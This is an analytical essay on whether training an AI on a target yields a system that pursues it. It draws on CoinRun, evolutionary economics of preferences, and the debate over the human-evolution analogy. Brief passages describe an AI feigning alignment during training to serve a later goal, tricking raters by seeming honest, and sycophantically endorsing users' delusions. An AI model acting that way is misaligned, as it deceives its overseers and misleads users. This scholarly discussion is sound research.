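This is a strong objection to treating all solutions as equally likely. Bertrand's paradox, which *counting arguments in ai safety* (2026) applies to AI, adds another. The probability that a random chord of a circle is longer than the side of an equilateral triangle that just fits inside depends on how we choose the chord. It is 1/3 if we choose the two endpoints at random, 1/2 if we choose the midpoint along a random radius, and 1/4 if we choose the midpoint at random from anywhere inside the circle. Each method treats a different set of possibilities as equally likely, and the word "random" doesn't specify which set to use, whether we are choosing a chord or a goal.

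The example with 20 conditions shows how far such answers can differ, again by original arithmetic. Any "and" rule with at least eight conditions scores above 0.99, and there are 910,596 of these. Only 794 of them contain no irrelevant condition, and so give yes whenever the target does. We can compare three ways of arriving at a rule that scores above 0.99:

- Picking one of the 910,596 at random gives one of the 794 about once in 1,150 attempts.
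- Starting from an empty rule and adding random conditions until it scores above 0.99 does so about once in 250 attempts.
- Always adding the condition that helps most does so every time, as long as the scores are precise enough to show a difference of 1/2,048.

All three have the same target and situations. Counting the possible rules is of little use unless we know how the learner moves among them.

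Still, Belrose and Pope's evidence does not show which goal a system learns. The new sums in the addition experiment came from the same range as the training examples. CoinRun agents do just as well on new levels from D, so their training also avoids an astronomical number of networks that would fail there. This shows that training has a strong bias towards rules that work throughout D, but not that it favours the coin over another rule that works equally well there. Belrose and Pope also cite more relevant evidence that training performance predicts performance on test data that looks fairly different, but CoinRun is an exception.

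Belrose and Pope also object, more fundamentally, to looking for a precise inner goal behind the behaviour. In their view, talk of goals summarises what a system does, and Fodor wrongly assumed that there must be an exact fact about what the frog is aiming at. Evolution and training need only produce systems that behave well in the situations they are likely to meet.

The practical problem remains, though Belrose and Pope may be right about inner goals. A frog that snaps at any dot and a frog that snaps only at flies will behave differently once there are dots that are not flies, whether or not either has an inner goal. Belrose and Pope accept that a difference in goals must change behaviour in some possible situation. It then matters whether the system will meet such a situation, and whether anyone will have tested it there first.

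Critics who responded to Belrose and Pope's essay argued that we should count settings of a network's parameters. Many more settings produce simple functions than complex ones, so this count does predict that networks generalise. It would also predict the result in CoinRun, where networks learned the coin-seeking rule once a few levels contained a moved coin. The other rules that fit those levels are mostly strange and complicated, so fewer settings produce them.

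One of the critics added that the success might not carry over to a system that understood it was in training. Moving the coin worked because the CoinRun agents acted on whatever rule they had learned, so those with a wrong rule got less reward. A system with long-term plans might collect the coin in every training level, wherever it was, because it expected this to serve some other goal later. More levels could not then distinguish between the possible goals, since all of them would lead to the same moves. The CoinRun agents could not plan this way, so these experiments cannot show how likely training is to produce a system that does.

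## Why did natural selection give animals proxies for fitness?

CoinRun agents learned to run right because running right was never a mistake in their training levels. Animals also pursue things that are only correlated with fitness, such as food, warmth and sex. Some economists think the reason is more systematic in animals, because an animal that wanted only descendants would usually have left fewer of them than one that wanted these things.

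### Preferences that make up for ignorance

In *Information, evolution and utility*, Samuelson and Swinkels (2006) asked why people want anything other than descendants if only descendants count in evolution. Economists describe what an agent wants with a *utility function*, which assigns higher numbers to outcomes the agent wants more. The agent picks the action with the highest expected utility by its own estimates.

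In their model, an agent can accept or reject an option, such as eating some food it has found. If it accepts, it survives to reproduce with probability p, and if it rejects, with probability q. Both probabilities change from one occasion to the next. The agent sees noisy signs of each and turns them into an estimate, δ, of the difference p − q. Reproducing is worth 1 to the agent, and the act of accepting is worth a further amount y, whatever comes of it. The agent therefore accepts when

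δ + y > 0.

An agent with y = 0 cares only about reproducing and eats only when it expects eating to help it reproduce. If y is above zero, the agent likes eating for its own sake.

Mutation varies y, and agents with the most successful value take over the population. Samuelson and Swinkels proved that the best y satisfies

E[p − q | δ = −y] = 0.

The left-hand side is the true average advantage of accepting when the agent is exactly undecided. The agent should be undecided only when the two options are equally good. If its estimates are right in these close cases, y = 0 is best, and an agent that cares only about offspring does better than one with a taste for food. If it underestimates the value of eating in close cases, the best y is positive.

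Samuelson and Swinkels argue that selection changes tastes instead of correcting the estimates because it is much easier to change a taste than to build in knowledge. If some animals like carrots a little more than others, those that like them the right amount leave the most descendants, and none of them needs to know why. To build a brain that knows how vitamin A affects health and, in turn, births, mutation would have to happen to produce a large set of correct beliefs. No animal can discover such links by trial and error in time to use them.

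The model represents this difficulty by assuming that the agent must turn every kind of sign into an estimate by the same rule. Samuelson and Swinkels admit that this strong assumption is unrealistic, but say that any real brain must be coarse compared with the variety of situations it meets. In one of their examples, the agent sees p perfectly, and p is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. Its chance of success if it rejects is always 1/3, but its information about this chance is pure noise. The best y is then 1/3. By a calculation not in their paper, the agent succeeds 50% of the time with y = 0 and 52.5% with y = 1/3, and would succeed 55.6% of the time if it knew everything. The taste therefore closes a little under half of the gap between the agent's success rate without it and the rate with full knowledge.

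### An example with one misjudged consequence

Suppose an animal has a 50% chance of reproducing if it stays in its burrow. If it goes out to eat a certain fruit, the calories add 4 percentage points to that chance and a vitamin adds 10, but the risk from predators lowers it. The animal can judge the calories and the predators accurately but knows nothing about the vitamin. Days come in three equally common kinds, which differ only in the risk from predators.

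| Risk from predators | True advantage of eating | Animal's estimate | y = 0 | y = 0.10 | y = 0.14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | +0.12 | +0.02 | eats | eats | eats |
| 0.08 | +0.06 | −0.04 | stays | eats | eats |
| 0.16 | −0.02 | −0.12 | stays | stays | eats |
| Average chance of reproducing | | | 0.540 | 0.560 | 0.553 |

The best strength for the animal's taste for fruit is 0.10, the value of the vitamin alone. Before counting the risk from predators, the fruit is worth 0.14 in total, but an animal that liked it that much would count the calories twice and go out on days when it should stay in. Samuelson and Swinkels make the same point about courtship. An animal that likes sex, and knows which behaviour leads to it, doesn't need a separate taste for courting.

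In the same example, if the animal could get the vitamin safely elsewhere, it would still go out on days of middling risk, even though the risk would now outweigh the benefit. If it somehow learned about the vitamin but kept its taste for the fruit, it would count the vitamin twice and eat on all three kinds of day, and its average would fall from 0.560 to 0.553. Knowledge gained after a preference has formed does not remove the preference, and can make the animal's choices worse for a while.

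Here the animal makes the same error every day. When errors vary, the best taste depends only on the errors in close cases, because a taste changes the decision only when the agent is nearly undecided. Suppose the true advantage of eating is 0.1 plus half of the agent's estimate. When the estimate is 0.6, the true advantage is 0.4, so an agent that usually faces such cases overestimates the value of food on average. But when the estimate is −0.2, the true advantage is zero, so the agent needs a taste for food of 0.2, even though it is usually too optimistic about food. If the estimates were less informative, so that the true advantage was 0.1 plus a tenth of the estimate, the best taste would rise to 1, enough to override almost any estimate the agent made. Samuelson and Swinkels suggest that the urges to blink and to cough are like this.

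They use similar reasoning to explain why people fear snakes more than mushrooms. Suppose crossing a snake-infested swamp carries a 1 in 1,000 chance of a fatal bite and is otherwise uneventful. Eating a poisonous mushroom kills 2 times in 1,000 and otherwise makes the eater ill. The mushroom is twice as deadly per attempt, but someone who wrongly believes it is safe almost always survives and learns from the illness. Someone who wrongly believes the swamp is safe gets no warning, and has a 63% chance of dying within 1,000 crossings. An inborn fear is therefore most useful when people are likely to die before they can learn from experience.

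An agent may have reliable information about a hunting trip but an unreliable belief that food will stay plentiful, even though the reward in both cases is the same steak. Samuelson and Swinkels show that selection can then favour an extra displeasure at leaving a steak uneaten when it is in plain sight. The agent becomes hard to dissuade from eating a steak in front of it, but can still call off a dangerous hunt. The same displeasure leads people to prefer keeping cashews in the pantry, where they can't see them.

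### Nature as employer

Rayo and Robson (2012), in *Biology and the Arguments of Utility*, describe the same problem as one of delegation. In what economists call a *principal-agent problem*, one party, the principal, has to rely on another, the agent, who knows things the principal does not. The owner of a firm, for example, cannot watch everything the manager does, and so designs a contract that makes the manager want the firm to profit. In the biological version, which the economist Ken Binmore proposed in 1994, nature is the principal and an animal is the agent. Unusually for an employer, nature sets what the agent wants, but it cannot tell the agent anything.

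Nature "knows" that food is good only in the metaphorical sense that, over many generations, animals with an appetite left more offspring than animals without one. The animal knows where today's food is, which past selection could not have determined.

Rayo and Robson consider two simple solutions and reject both as unrealistic. If animals were born with everything nature knows, they could want offspring alone. If their desires could depend on every detail of their surroundings, selection could make each animal an automaton that wanted exactly the right act in each situation. In the remaining case, the animal lacks nature's information and its desires cannot follow every local detail. Rayo and Robson prove that, under certain conditions, the following utility function still leads it to the best choice:

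utility = offspring + α(x, s).

Here x is the action, s is nature's information, and α is a correction that makes some actions attractive in themselves. The proof assumes, among other things, that a higher signal of either kind always calls for a higher action. It also shows that, except in special cases, utility from offspring alone would lead to the wrong choice.

Suppose an animal must decide how much food to store for the winter, and that its fitness falls with the square of the distance from the right amount. The evolutionary record points to 10 units. This year's weather, which only the animal can see, points to 6. If the record is three times as precise as the weather, the best estimate is ¾ × 10 + ¼ × 6 = 9. An animal that knew only about the weather and cared only about offspring would store 6. Rayo and Robson's formula gives it the utility

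−(x − right amount)² − 3(x − 10)²,

so it also dislikes departing from 10, for no reason it could give. The animal expects the right amount to be 6, and the compromise that maximises its utility is 9. Had the weather been the better guide, the second term would have been weaker, and with perfect local information it would have vanished.

Rayo and Robson illustrate this with a hike across Baffin Island. Rivers are the greater danger overall because hikers have to cross so many of them, but hikers worry more about polar bears. An inborn fear of bears can safely govern behavior because hikers rarely have a good reason to approach one, but they often have good reasons to cross a river, so that decision is better left to their judgement. In a later version of the paper, Rayo and Robson (2013) conclude more bluntly that the strength of an evolved preference depends on how ignorant the individual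 is of the outcome's significance.

This theorem describes the animal's choices but does not settle what it ultimately wants. As Rayo and Robson note, the number of offspring depends on the action and the circumstances, so the formula can be rewritten as a utility function over those two things, with no separate term for offspring. Skalse and colleagues' work on rewards showed the same ambiguity. Selection for storing the right amount of food can produce an animal that wants offspring and also likes having plenty of stored food, or one that has never wanted offspring.

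### Too few offspring to learn from

Even an animal that wanted offspring could hardly learn from experience how to get them. *Biological Foundations of Economic Behavior* (Robson and Robalino, 2025), a review of the field, gives an example with two options. Option A yields two offspring with probability 2/3 and one otherwise. Option B yields two with probability 1/3 and one otherwise. An individual that tries each once, then commits to whichever produced more, tossing a coin if they tie, chooses B, the worse option, one time in three.

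An individual born with a preference for A always chooses correctly and averages 5/3 offspring, against 14/9 for the one that experiments, not counting the trials. This is an advantage of only 7% per generation, but after ten generations its line would be about twice as large as the experimenter's. The experimenter would need twelve trials of each option to bring its error rate below 5%, and few animals breed 24 times before settling on an option.

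Food gives much quicker feedback. An animal that values food for its own sake can compare many foraging spots in a week, long before any of them has affected its offspring. Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* describes a scaffold of such intermediate rewards, including those for play and exploration. Play and exploration have no immediate use, but they teach an animal skills it will need later. The intermediate rewards are staged targets, like those that make a parity learnable in the earlier sections, and the staging takes place within a single life.

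### What genes can point to

In Samuelson and Swinkels's model, selection can make an agent value reproduction directly, though they accept limits on how finely it can distinguish actions and attach utilities to them. Turner (2022), in *Human values and biases are inaccessible to the genome*, argues for a more specific limit involving the concepts a brain learns. A person learns the concept of death after birth, and nobody can predict which neurons will represent it, so genes cannot easily specify a circuit that detects thoughts of death and responds with fear. They can specify circuits that use the senses, because sensory cells grow in predictable places. For instance, a crude detector for cute faces could connect the retina to the brain's reward system.

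Turner compares this to trying to build an AI that values trees. The AI will presumably learn what trees are, but before training, nobody can write a program that finds that concept inside the AI and counts the trees the AI believes exist.

Genes might be able to find learned concepts by position if those concepts form in much the same place in everyone. Turner objects that brains develop very differently in people born blind. If concern for others depended on a circuit wired to the usual location of the concept of a person, people born blind should lack that concern, but they don't. Turner put the chance that genes can access several interesting mental events at under 4%, raised it to 8% after a conversation, and later lowered it to 3%.

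A comment on *The heritability of human values*, an essay that uses behaviour genetics to criticise this kind of argument, supports Turner by comparing the number of human genes, about 25,000, with the number of synapses, roughly 100 trillion. That is some four billion synapses per gene, which makes it very unlikely that genes specify each of an adult's desires, though they could still specify a few important ones.

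Readers of Turner's essay raised two better objections. The first was that bodies regulated hunger and responded to danger long before there was a cortex. The newer parts of the brain learn partly by predicting signals from these older systems, so the concept of an armed stranger becomes linked to fear without any gene having to locate that concept in the brain. Turner agreed that the essay should have discussed this, but asked for evidence that the link extends to abstract concepts. The second objection was that genes can encode a rough detector that picks out a learned concept while it is forming. For example, a newly hatched chick follows any large thing that moves nearby, which is nearly always a parent, and in time it learns to recognise that particular bird. If the first large moving thing is a human or a glider, the chick follows that instead.

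Both mechanisms seem plausible, and both rely on proxies: the genes supply a signal that usually accompanies the right thing, and the animal learns the rest. Experiments with monkeys, which Rayo and Robson cite for another purpose, fit this picture. The monkeys were not born afraid of snakes, but they readily learned to fear them after watching another monkey react with fear. It was much harder to teach them to fear flowers, so something inborn had made the fear of snakes easier to learn.

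Social instincts are probably the hardest case for Turner. In *Symbol grounding & human social instincts*, Byrnes uses rodent studies to argue that small groups of neurons, especially in the hypothalamus, can control innate social reactions. But Byrnes also thinks it is difficult to connect such circuits to learned concepts, and calls this the symbol grounding problem.

Fitness itself is very hard for an animal to access. No sense organ detects how many copies of a gene exist, and nobody had the concept of fitness until modern biologists developed it.

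### Whose offspring count?

Korb and Brumley (2015), in *The Evolution of Utility, Or Why Is Sex Fun?*, object that the economists' models measure success by an individual's own offspring, whereas selection favours inclusive fitness, which also counts effects on relatives. Suppose an animal that helps its sister has 0.1 fewer offspring as a result, and the sister has 0.3 more. The sister shares half the animal's genes, so the net effect on inclusive fitness is 0.5 × 0.3 − 0.1 = +0.05. Selection therefore favours helping, but an animal with perfect knowledge that cared only about its own offspring would refuse to help.

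This correction is fair, but it hardly weakens the main argument. If "success" in Samuelson and Swinkels's model means inclusive fitness, the mathematics stays the same, but the ideal agent wants copies of its genes rather than children. That agent would need to know even more, including who its relatives are and how its actions affect their breeding, so there would be more gaps in its knowledge for proxies to fill.

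Korb and Brumley accept that utilities fill gaps in an agent's foresight. They reject the further claim, which they attribute to the economists Samuelson and Swinkels, that utility is therefore unrelated to the fitness value of an action. They are right that this doesn't follow. If an animal systematically underestimated how good the good actions are, the best actions would also be the most enjoyable. But Samuelson and Swinkels do not seem to make this claim, since they say that choices with a large expected benefit will tend to have a large utility.

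To support their view, Korb and Brumley simulated a population of agents that chose between two actions. The agents' liking for one action correlated positively with their fitness when they underestimated that action and negatively when they overestimated it, but both correlations were tiny, about 0.012 in size. The order in which preferences and prediction evolved had a clearer effect. Among agents that began by underestimating the action, the average liking for it reached 0.84 when preferences evolved first, 0.63 when both evolved from the start, and 0.40 when prediction evolved first.

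These numbers are hard to interpret because the true chances of success never changed during a run. Under those conditions, any liking strong enough to change the decision does as well as any other, so its exact size may be largely due to chance. Still, the order of events matters for real animals too. Korb and Brumley suggest that simple feelings guided behaviour long before animals could predict much. If so, selection shaped the first preferences in animals with almost no foresight, and animals that could plan inherited them.

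### When selection should favour proxies

As Frank's equation showed, selection cannot strengthen a desire that does not vary. Learners without the concept of a goal cannot differ in how much they want it, so selection has to act on desires for things they can already detect. If a learner has the concept but cannot tell which actions serve the goal, Samuelson and Swinkels's condition applies, and some direct liking for those actions improves its choices. We should therefore expect proxies where a learner lacks either the concept or the causal knowledge when its preferences form.

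The prediction is weaker in the other direction, because a learner that has both the concept and the knowledge may still have a proxy, even though the proxy no longer brings any advantage. The proxy may have formed earlier, like the animal's taste for fruit, or it may lead to the same choices as the intended goal everywhere in D, in which case selection cannot remove it.

This account predicts that, between two foods of equal fitness value, animals will have a stronger inborn taste for one whose benefit shows only in their offspring than for one whose benefit they can feel within the hour. If animals liked both equally from birth, that would count against the account and suggest that preferences simply follow fitness value, whatever the animal can foresee. Turner's part of the argument would fail if chicks raised without any of the usual cues still recognised their own parents at first sight.

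The most informative evidence would come from a learner that had the concept of the intended goal, and knew how to achieve it, before anyone began to shape its preferences. If such learners still regularly acquired proxies, ignorance could not be the main explanation. CoinRun does not provide this test because its networks started with random parameters and no concept of a coin. They then trained on levels where the coin was at the right-hand end, so either their initial ignorance or the coin's position could explain why they ran right.

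## What does the human case show about AI training?

Humans are the only animals that have worked out what natural selection was favouring in them. Biologists have had the concept of inclusive genetic fitness since 1964, but hardly anyone who learns about it tries to maximise it, and many people use contraception.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), wrote about this puzzle in an early essay, *Thou Art Godshatter*, and later drew a warning from it in MIRI's *AGI Ruin* (2022). He and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, returned to it in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). The book argues that losing control is "the default outcome of building superhuman AI", as AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025) puts it. The relevant chapter is titled "You Don't Get What You Train For", according to the book's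 *Resources for Chapter 4*. Soares began with the same comparison when the host of the podcast Clearer Thinking asked why the helpfulness of today's chatbots was no reason for hope.

### The argument

1. Natural selection favoured inclusive genetic fitness in our ancestors, and nothing else.
2. Humans do not pursue inclusive genetic fitness as such.
3. AI training resembles natural selection in the respects that matter here.
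4. So training an AI on a target, even an exact and simple one, need not produce an AI that pursues that target.

Yudkowsky goes further than this cautious conclusion. He calls humans the only known case in which an outer optimisation process produced a general intelligence, and he thinks there are deep theoretical reasons why the next case should turn out the same way. One reason is that training can correct a false belief, because it leads to wrong predictions, but not a wrong goal that leads to high-scoring behaviour in every training case. The CoinRun agents that ran to the right had such a goal. He concludes that abilities will carry over to new situations better than goals will.

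He also thinks the failure may come late. He estimates that farming began about 40,000 years into a 50,000-year rise in human abilities, and that people's behaviour still served fitness well enough at that point. That changed later, and quickly by evolutionary standards, with contraception and other technology. An observer who checked on humans at any time before that would have found little wrong.

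Kaj Sotala, a critic of the argument, distinguishes two versions of it in the discussion below *Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength, not the selection target* (2023). Sotala accepts the weak version, that an AI trained to do X in one setting may not keep doing X if the setting changes enough, but rejects the strong version, that we should then expect the AI to depart so far from X that its behaviour becomes unrecognisable.

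### Was fitness the target?

Sotala objects to the first premise. Most peppered moths in England were once light-coloured, because birds found them harder to see. When soot blackened the cities, dark moths survived better and became more common, and when the air cleared, the light ones returned. Sotala argues that fitness was never the target of this selection, only a measure of how strongly it favoured whichever colour was doing well.

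Suppose a breeder who likes light moths has 100 moths, which carry 120 copies of a gene variant for light wings and 80 copies of one for dark wings. The breeder lets 80 of them breed, choosing more of the light ones. If each of these passes on 100 gene copies, the next generation gets 5,400 copies of the light variant and 2,600 of the dark. The fitness of the light variant is therefore 5,400/120 = 45, and that of the dark variant is 2,600/80 = 32.5. The breeder was aiming at light moths. It would be odd to say that the aim was fitness, since whatever a breeder aims at will have the higher fitness by definition.

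Selection can reverse direction even when the physical environment stays the same. Bacteria that make a toxin and its antidote kill their rivals and take over. Once every survivor has the antidote, making the toxin wastes energy, so selection favours bacteria that stop. Making the antidote then wastes energy too, and after it disappears, making the toxin is an advantage again.

One commenter replied that the breeder differs from the birds because the breeder picks a colour and fitness follows from that choice. In nature, the favoured colour changes with the surroundings, so colour is only a means to the constant end of survival and reproduction. The commenter compared this to the training of AlphaGo, a Go-playing program that learned partly by playing against itself, where a tactic that wins games early on may lose them later. Sotala answered that AlphaGo's training always rewarded a winning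 board and so shaped the program directly towards winning, whereas evolution gave humans many separate desires.

Sotala seems right about the wording. In Sober's sense, there is selection only for what causes reproductive success, and fitness is that success rather than a cause of it. But the argument still works if its first premise is only that one kind of score, the number of gene copies, determined which variants spread. Training a language model is similar, in that one task may reward brevity and another thoroughness, and they have only the score in common.

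This rewording limits what the argument can show. Evolution has a score but no intended goal, since, as Soares accepts, it isn't the sort of thing that can want anything. An AI trainer has both, and they can differ. Suppose a trainer scores a coding model by how many tests its programs pass, but wants programs that work. A model that had the goal of writing working programs, and didn't care about the tests, would be like humans in not pursuing its score, yet it would have the goal the trainer intended. The human case therefore shows that a system need not adopt its score as a goal, but not whether it will adopt the goal its trainer intended.

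### Do humans pursue fitness after all?

In *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* (2023), Jacob Cannell argues that the human case is a success. He rates humans as more than 10,000 times as successful in evolutionary terms as a typical great ape species. If intelligence had made brains pursue the wrong things, we might expect to find the ruins of clever species that stopped reproducing, but we find none. Cannell concedes that this evidence is subject to a selection effect, since we would not exist if our ancestors had died out this way.

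Commenters objected that Cannell was wrong to measure success by population size. Selection within a species favours genes that become more common relative to their rivals, whether or not the species benefits. Suppose carriers of a gene always have 5% more offspring than non-carriers, but the gene also harms carriers and non-carriers alike, reducing everyone's number of offspring by 20% once the whole population carries it. The gene still spreads, because carriers do better than non-carriers at every stage. By the end, each individual has 1.05 × 0.8 = 0.84 times as many offspring as before. Population size therefore doesn't show how well a population's members do what selection favours. Cannell replied that selection also acts on groups and whole species, and that humans count as a success on any reasonable measure.

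Even if we accept Cannell's measure, a large human population shows only that a collection of proxies can produce a very high score for a long time. This is reassuring to anyone who cares only about the score, but it does not show that humans want what the score measures.

Cannell argues that people could want fitness without having a word for it, and that a Sumerian who lived for the success of children and kin was pursuing it as explicitly as anyone could at the time. Sotala points out that many people want children for their own sake. In a 2022 poll, 78% of respondents either had children or wanted them. Katja Grace, in *Have we really forsaken natural selection*, likewise finds humans "weirdly aligned with natural selection", more so than she could easily explain.

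Sotala also denies that contraception broke a link that had held until then. People have always had ways to limit their families, including infanticide and neglect. Among the Ache, a foraging people of Paraguay, parents disposed of about a fifth of their children. Anthropologists who studied the Ayoreo of Bolivia recorded infanticide after 54 of 141 births. Foragers, for whom small children are a burden, tend to have small families, while farmers, who can put children to work, have larger ones. On this account, humans evolved to weigh children against other things and still do so in much the same way.

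This is good evidence against the story in which people only ever wanted sex and had children by accident. The critic who raised AlphaGo accepts that the desires are old, but says the point was always that the same desires now lead to different results because the surroundings have changed. Cannell's readers similarly observed that the people with the most freedom to choose how many children to have were choosing to have fewer. The world average was then about 2.3 children per woman, slightly above the 2.1 that keeps a population stable, but many rich countries were well below 2.1.

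Soares had answered the point about wanting children a year earlier, in *Humans aren't fitness maximizers* (2022). He asks parents whether switching their children from genes to silicon would destroy nearly everything they value in them. He also imagines an offer to kill you and use your atoms to build something that spreads your genes as effectively as possible. Someone who wanted only fitness would accept eagerly, but almost everyone else would be appalled. These examples convincingly support the literal claim that humans aren't fitness maximizers. Caring about one's children is a different goal from caring about copies of one's genes, though for most of history the two led to the same actions.

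Evolutionary psychologists reached the same view on other grounds. In a comment on Soares's essay, Geoffrey Miller recalled that models from before the 1980s often treated animals as fitness maximisers, but mostly as a convenient simplification. In the late 1980s, Leda Cosmides and John Tooby replaced this with the idea that animals carry out particular adaptations, which respond to things that usually correlated with fitness, such as food, mates and kin.

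So the second premise is true, but it leaves open how much the difference matters. Soares separates it from the much more controversial claim that if an AI valued goodness only in the way humans value fitness, the future would not be particularly good. His reason is that two goals that roughly agree in ordinary conditions can require very different actions when a powerful system pursues one of them to an extreme. That may be right, but humans have not yet pursued their own goals that far, so people who already consider the human case a disaster for fitness are partly relying on a prediction.

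Steven Byrnes found a deeper problem with scoring humans at all. The history of life so far is consistent with a score that counts only copies of physical DNA, but also with one that counts simulated DNA, or any other format that carries the same information. If people one day upload their minds to computers, they will have failed completely by the first standard and perhaps succeeded enormously by the others. We can't tell from anything that has happened so far which standard is right, just as we can't tell from ordinary CoinRun levels whether the goal is the coin or the right-hand end.

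### Is AI training like evolution?

Quintin Pope, who co-wrote the essay against counting arguments, rejects the comparison between evolution and AI training in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023). Evolution directly adjusts only the genome, which builds a brain with a way of learning and a set of innate rewards. The person's values then develop over a lifetime of experience. People come to like ice cream, for example, by eating it and finding it rewarding. Pope therefore thinks AI training is much closer to learning within one lifetime than to evolution.

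Pope concludes that ancestral and modern humans are the results of two separate training runs. For modern humans, a fresh copy of the same learning system grew up in a new environment and learned different things there, so it is hardly surprising that the results differ. This is different from training a system in one environment and then using it in another, as if ancestral humans had moved to the modern world.

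This is correct for what people learn to value. But the genome and the innate rewards it specifies did stay nearly the same while their surroundings changed. A liking for sweetness helped people choose food when the sweetest thing around was fruit or honey, and now it leads people to buy soft drinks. If the learned values correspond to an AI's goals, the innate rewards correspond to the reward function that developers write, which can also work well in one setting and badly in another.

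Pope's preferred comparison also involves proxies. In an earlier essay, he pointed out that most people would refuse to press a button that gave them the greatest possible pleasure but killed someone they loved, because they have learned to value particular people and things rather than reward itself. Those values are still understandably related to what was rewarding. For example, a person who grew up enjoying the company of dogs would be unlikely to rid the world of them after gaining great power. If AI training works like this, we should expect proxies that resemble what the training rewarded.

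Pope also offers an explanation for the sudden growth in human abilities that worries Yudkowsky. A brain that updates itself twice a second makes about 1.2 billion updates in a 20-year generation, while evolution makes one. In other animals, almost everything learned this way dies with the learner. Once humans could pass on even one part in 10,000 of what they learned through culture, knowledge grew about 100,000 times faster than evolution could have built it. Pope argues that AI developers have no similar store of discarded learning to draw on, because they already put most of their computing power into the learner. He thinks AI could still improve very quickly by other routes, such as AI systems doing AI research. This part of his argument covers how fast abilities grow but not what a system uses them for.

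Yudkowsky anticipated such objections, including that gradient descent passes more information to the learner than evolution does. He replied that critics were setting aside the only observed case of an outer process producing general intelligence in favour of cases that were not examples of it. But if we know why something happened, we can ask whether the same causes are present elsewhere, and it matters less that we have only one case. Evolution adjusts a genome, whereas AI training adjusts the network that acts. This difference is more important than the one between mutations and gradients, which the result of Whitelam and colleagues suggests is not what makes the human case special.

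Byrnes agrees with Pope that evolution is a poor model of AI training, but draws a warning from Pope's own comparison. Byrnes imagines a designer called Ev, working on the African savannah 100,000 years ago, who wants to make creatures with high genetic fitness. Ev gives them a powerful learning algorithm and a set of innate rewards and penalties. For example, injury hurts, so they avoid it, and sugar tastes good, especially when they are hungry. Ev tests the design on the savannah, fixes the faults and leaves.

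When Ev comes back today, some of the creatures avoid walking under ladders, and some take drugs to suppress the hunger Ev installed. Ev gave them an urge to explore so that they would learn the local terrain, but it now keeps many of them indoors exploring imaginary worlds on a screen. In this version, Ev corresponds to the AI's programmers, a human lifetime to a training run, and an adult human to a trained AI. Ev chose every reward on purpose, and no selection is involved.

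How much this should worry us depends on Ev's absence, which *A lens on the sharp left turn* also notes. A designer who stayed could have noticed the first sweet shop and changed the design. Byrnes expects that AIs will eventually act on their own for long periods and invent technology without detailed human approval, and the comparison is fair for such systems. It is a weaker guide to a system that its developers watch and retrain every few months. Ev's creatures also had no idea what Ev wanted, whereas a language model has been trained on a great deal of text about what people want.

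### Which differences matter?

The differences between human evolution and AI training do not all point the same way.

| | Human evolution | AI training | Effect on proxies |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the process adjusts | a genome, which builds a brain that learns | the network that acts | changes which ones arise |
| Concept of the goal | arrived after people's desires had formed | usually present after pretraining | less likely |
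| Situations and scoring | nobody chose them | developers choose them | less likely if they separate the goal from its proxies |
| Traits rewarded | many, and they changed over time | in principle one, in practice several | mainly changes which ones arise |
| Mistakes in the score | none | graders make mistakes | more likely |
| Response to failures | no one was watching | developers can test and retrain | less likely to last, if someone notices |

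Gradient descent can alter the circuits that turn a concept into an action. Genes, if Turner is right, can hardly influence learned concepts directly and have to work through the senses. An AI's proxy goals can therefore be far more abstract than a taste for sugar. But this finer control does not help to choose between two goals that lead to the same actions throughout training.

The order in which concepts and motives form probably matters most. Natural selection could not have aimed human motives at fitness, because no human had the concept. Carlsmith observed in a 2025 review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book that language models have to understand helpfulness, harmlessness and honesty early, because pretraining consists largely of human writing. Developers shape the models' motives afterwards. Learning the concepts first removes one of the two causes of proxies described in the previous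 section. It also removes part of the other, because a model knows a good deal about which actions are honest or helpful.

Carlsmith accepts that a model can understand honesty without caring about it. He thinks it plausible that the motives of current systems would look strange if we understood them properly. But he notes that fairly simple training has produced good behaviour that carries over reasonably well to new situations. He adds that people who count a model's lapses as evidence of strange motives ought to count its successes as evidence against such motives.

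The same knowledge also provides new proxies, since a model that has the concept of honesty also has the concept of seeming honest to its rater. The comparison with evolution may understate this problem, because an AI can trick a rater, whereas an animal cannot trick natural selection into counting descendants that do not exist. *AGI Ruin* adds that human raters make regular, predictable mistakes, so a system that learns exactly what they reward will also learn those mistakes. When raters prefer a pleasing falsehood to an unwelcome truth, a model scores higher by seeming honest than by being honest.

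In practice, AI developers reward a mixture of things, as evolution did, although Sotala hopes that training will do better than evolution because developers can reward one thing from the beginning. *Selective breeding as a better analogy for gradient descent* is optimistic about training overall and compares it to deliberate breeding, where someone chooses what to reward. The essay describes models that have learned to recognise when a distressed user believes something irrational and to gently guide the user back to reality. But the models sometimes endorse the delusion instead, which the essay attributes to another training objective, making people enjoy talking to them.

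### What one case can support

Humans are a counterexample to the claim that training on X always yields a system that pursues X, provided that "training" covers natural selection. Byrnes thinks refuting this claim is nearly the only good use for the human example. The CoinRun agents are another counterexample, but a sceptic can answer that they were too simple to understand what a coin was. That answer doesn't work for humans, who understand fitness perfectly well and are still not interested in it.

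We can learn very little from a single case about how often such failures happen. Suppose we initially thought every failure rate from 0 to 100% was equally likely, and then saw one randomly chosen case fail. By Bayes' rule, there would be a 95% probability that the true rate lay between 16% and 99%, so failure could be fairly uncommon or almost certain.

Even this is too generous, because the human case wasn't chosen at random. tailcalled points out in *Evolution's selection target depends on your weighting* that evolution also produced bacteria and trees. Yudkowsky can answer that only humans are generally intelligent, but that leaves a sample of one, which people discuss because it seems to have gone wrong. Applying this case to AI training also assumes that training is the same kind of process as evolution, which the differences in the table make doubtful.

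Any estimate of how often AI training will fail therefore has to come from something other than the human case, such as Yudkowsky's theoretical arguments or experiments on AI systems. Humans also don't provide the test proposed in the previous section, which needs a learner that understood the goal before its preferences were shaped, because they learned about fitness only after their desires were in place.

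## When people select on purpose, do they get what they intended?

Animal breeders, and engineers who evolve proteins or computer programs, select with a goal in mind. We can therefore compare what they wanted with what they got, which we can't do for natural selection because it had no intended goal.

### How breeders predict a response

Breeders estimate one generation of progress with the *breeder's equation*,

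R = h²S.

S is how far the chosen parents exceed the population's average, and R is how far their offspring exceed it. The trait's *heritability*, h², is the share of its variation that comes from genetic differences parents reliably pass on. Suppose mice turn a running wheel 4,000 times a day on average, and a breeder picks parents that average 6,000. If h² is 0.25, the offspring will average 4,500, because the parents could not pass on three quarters of their advantage.

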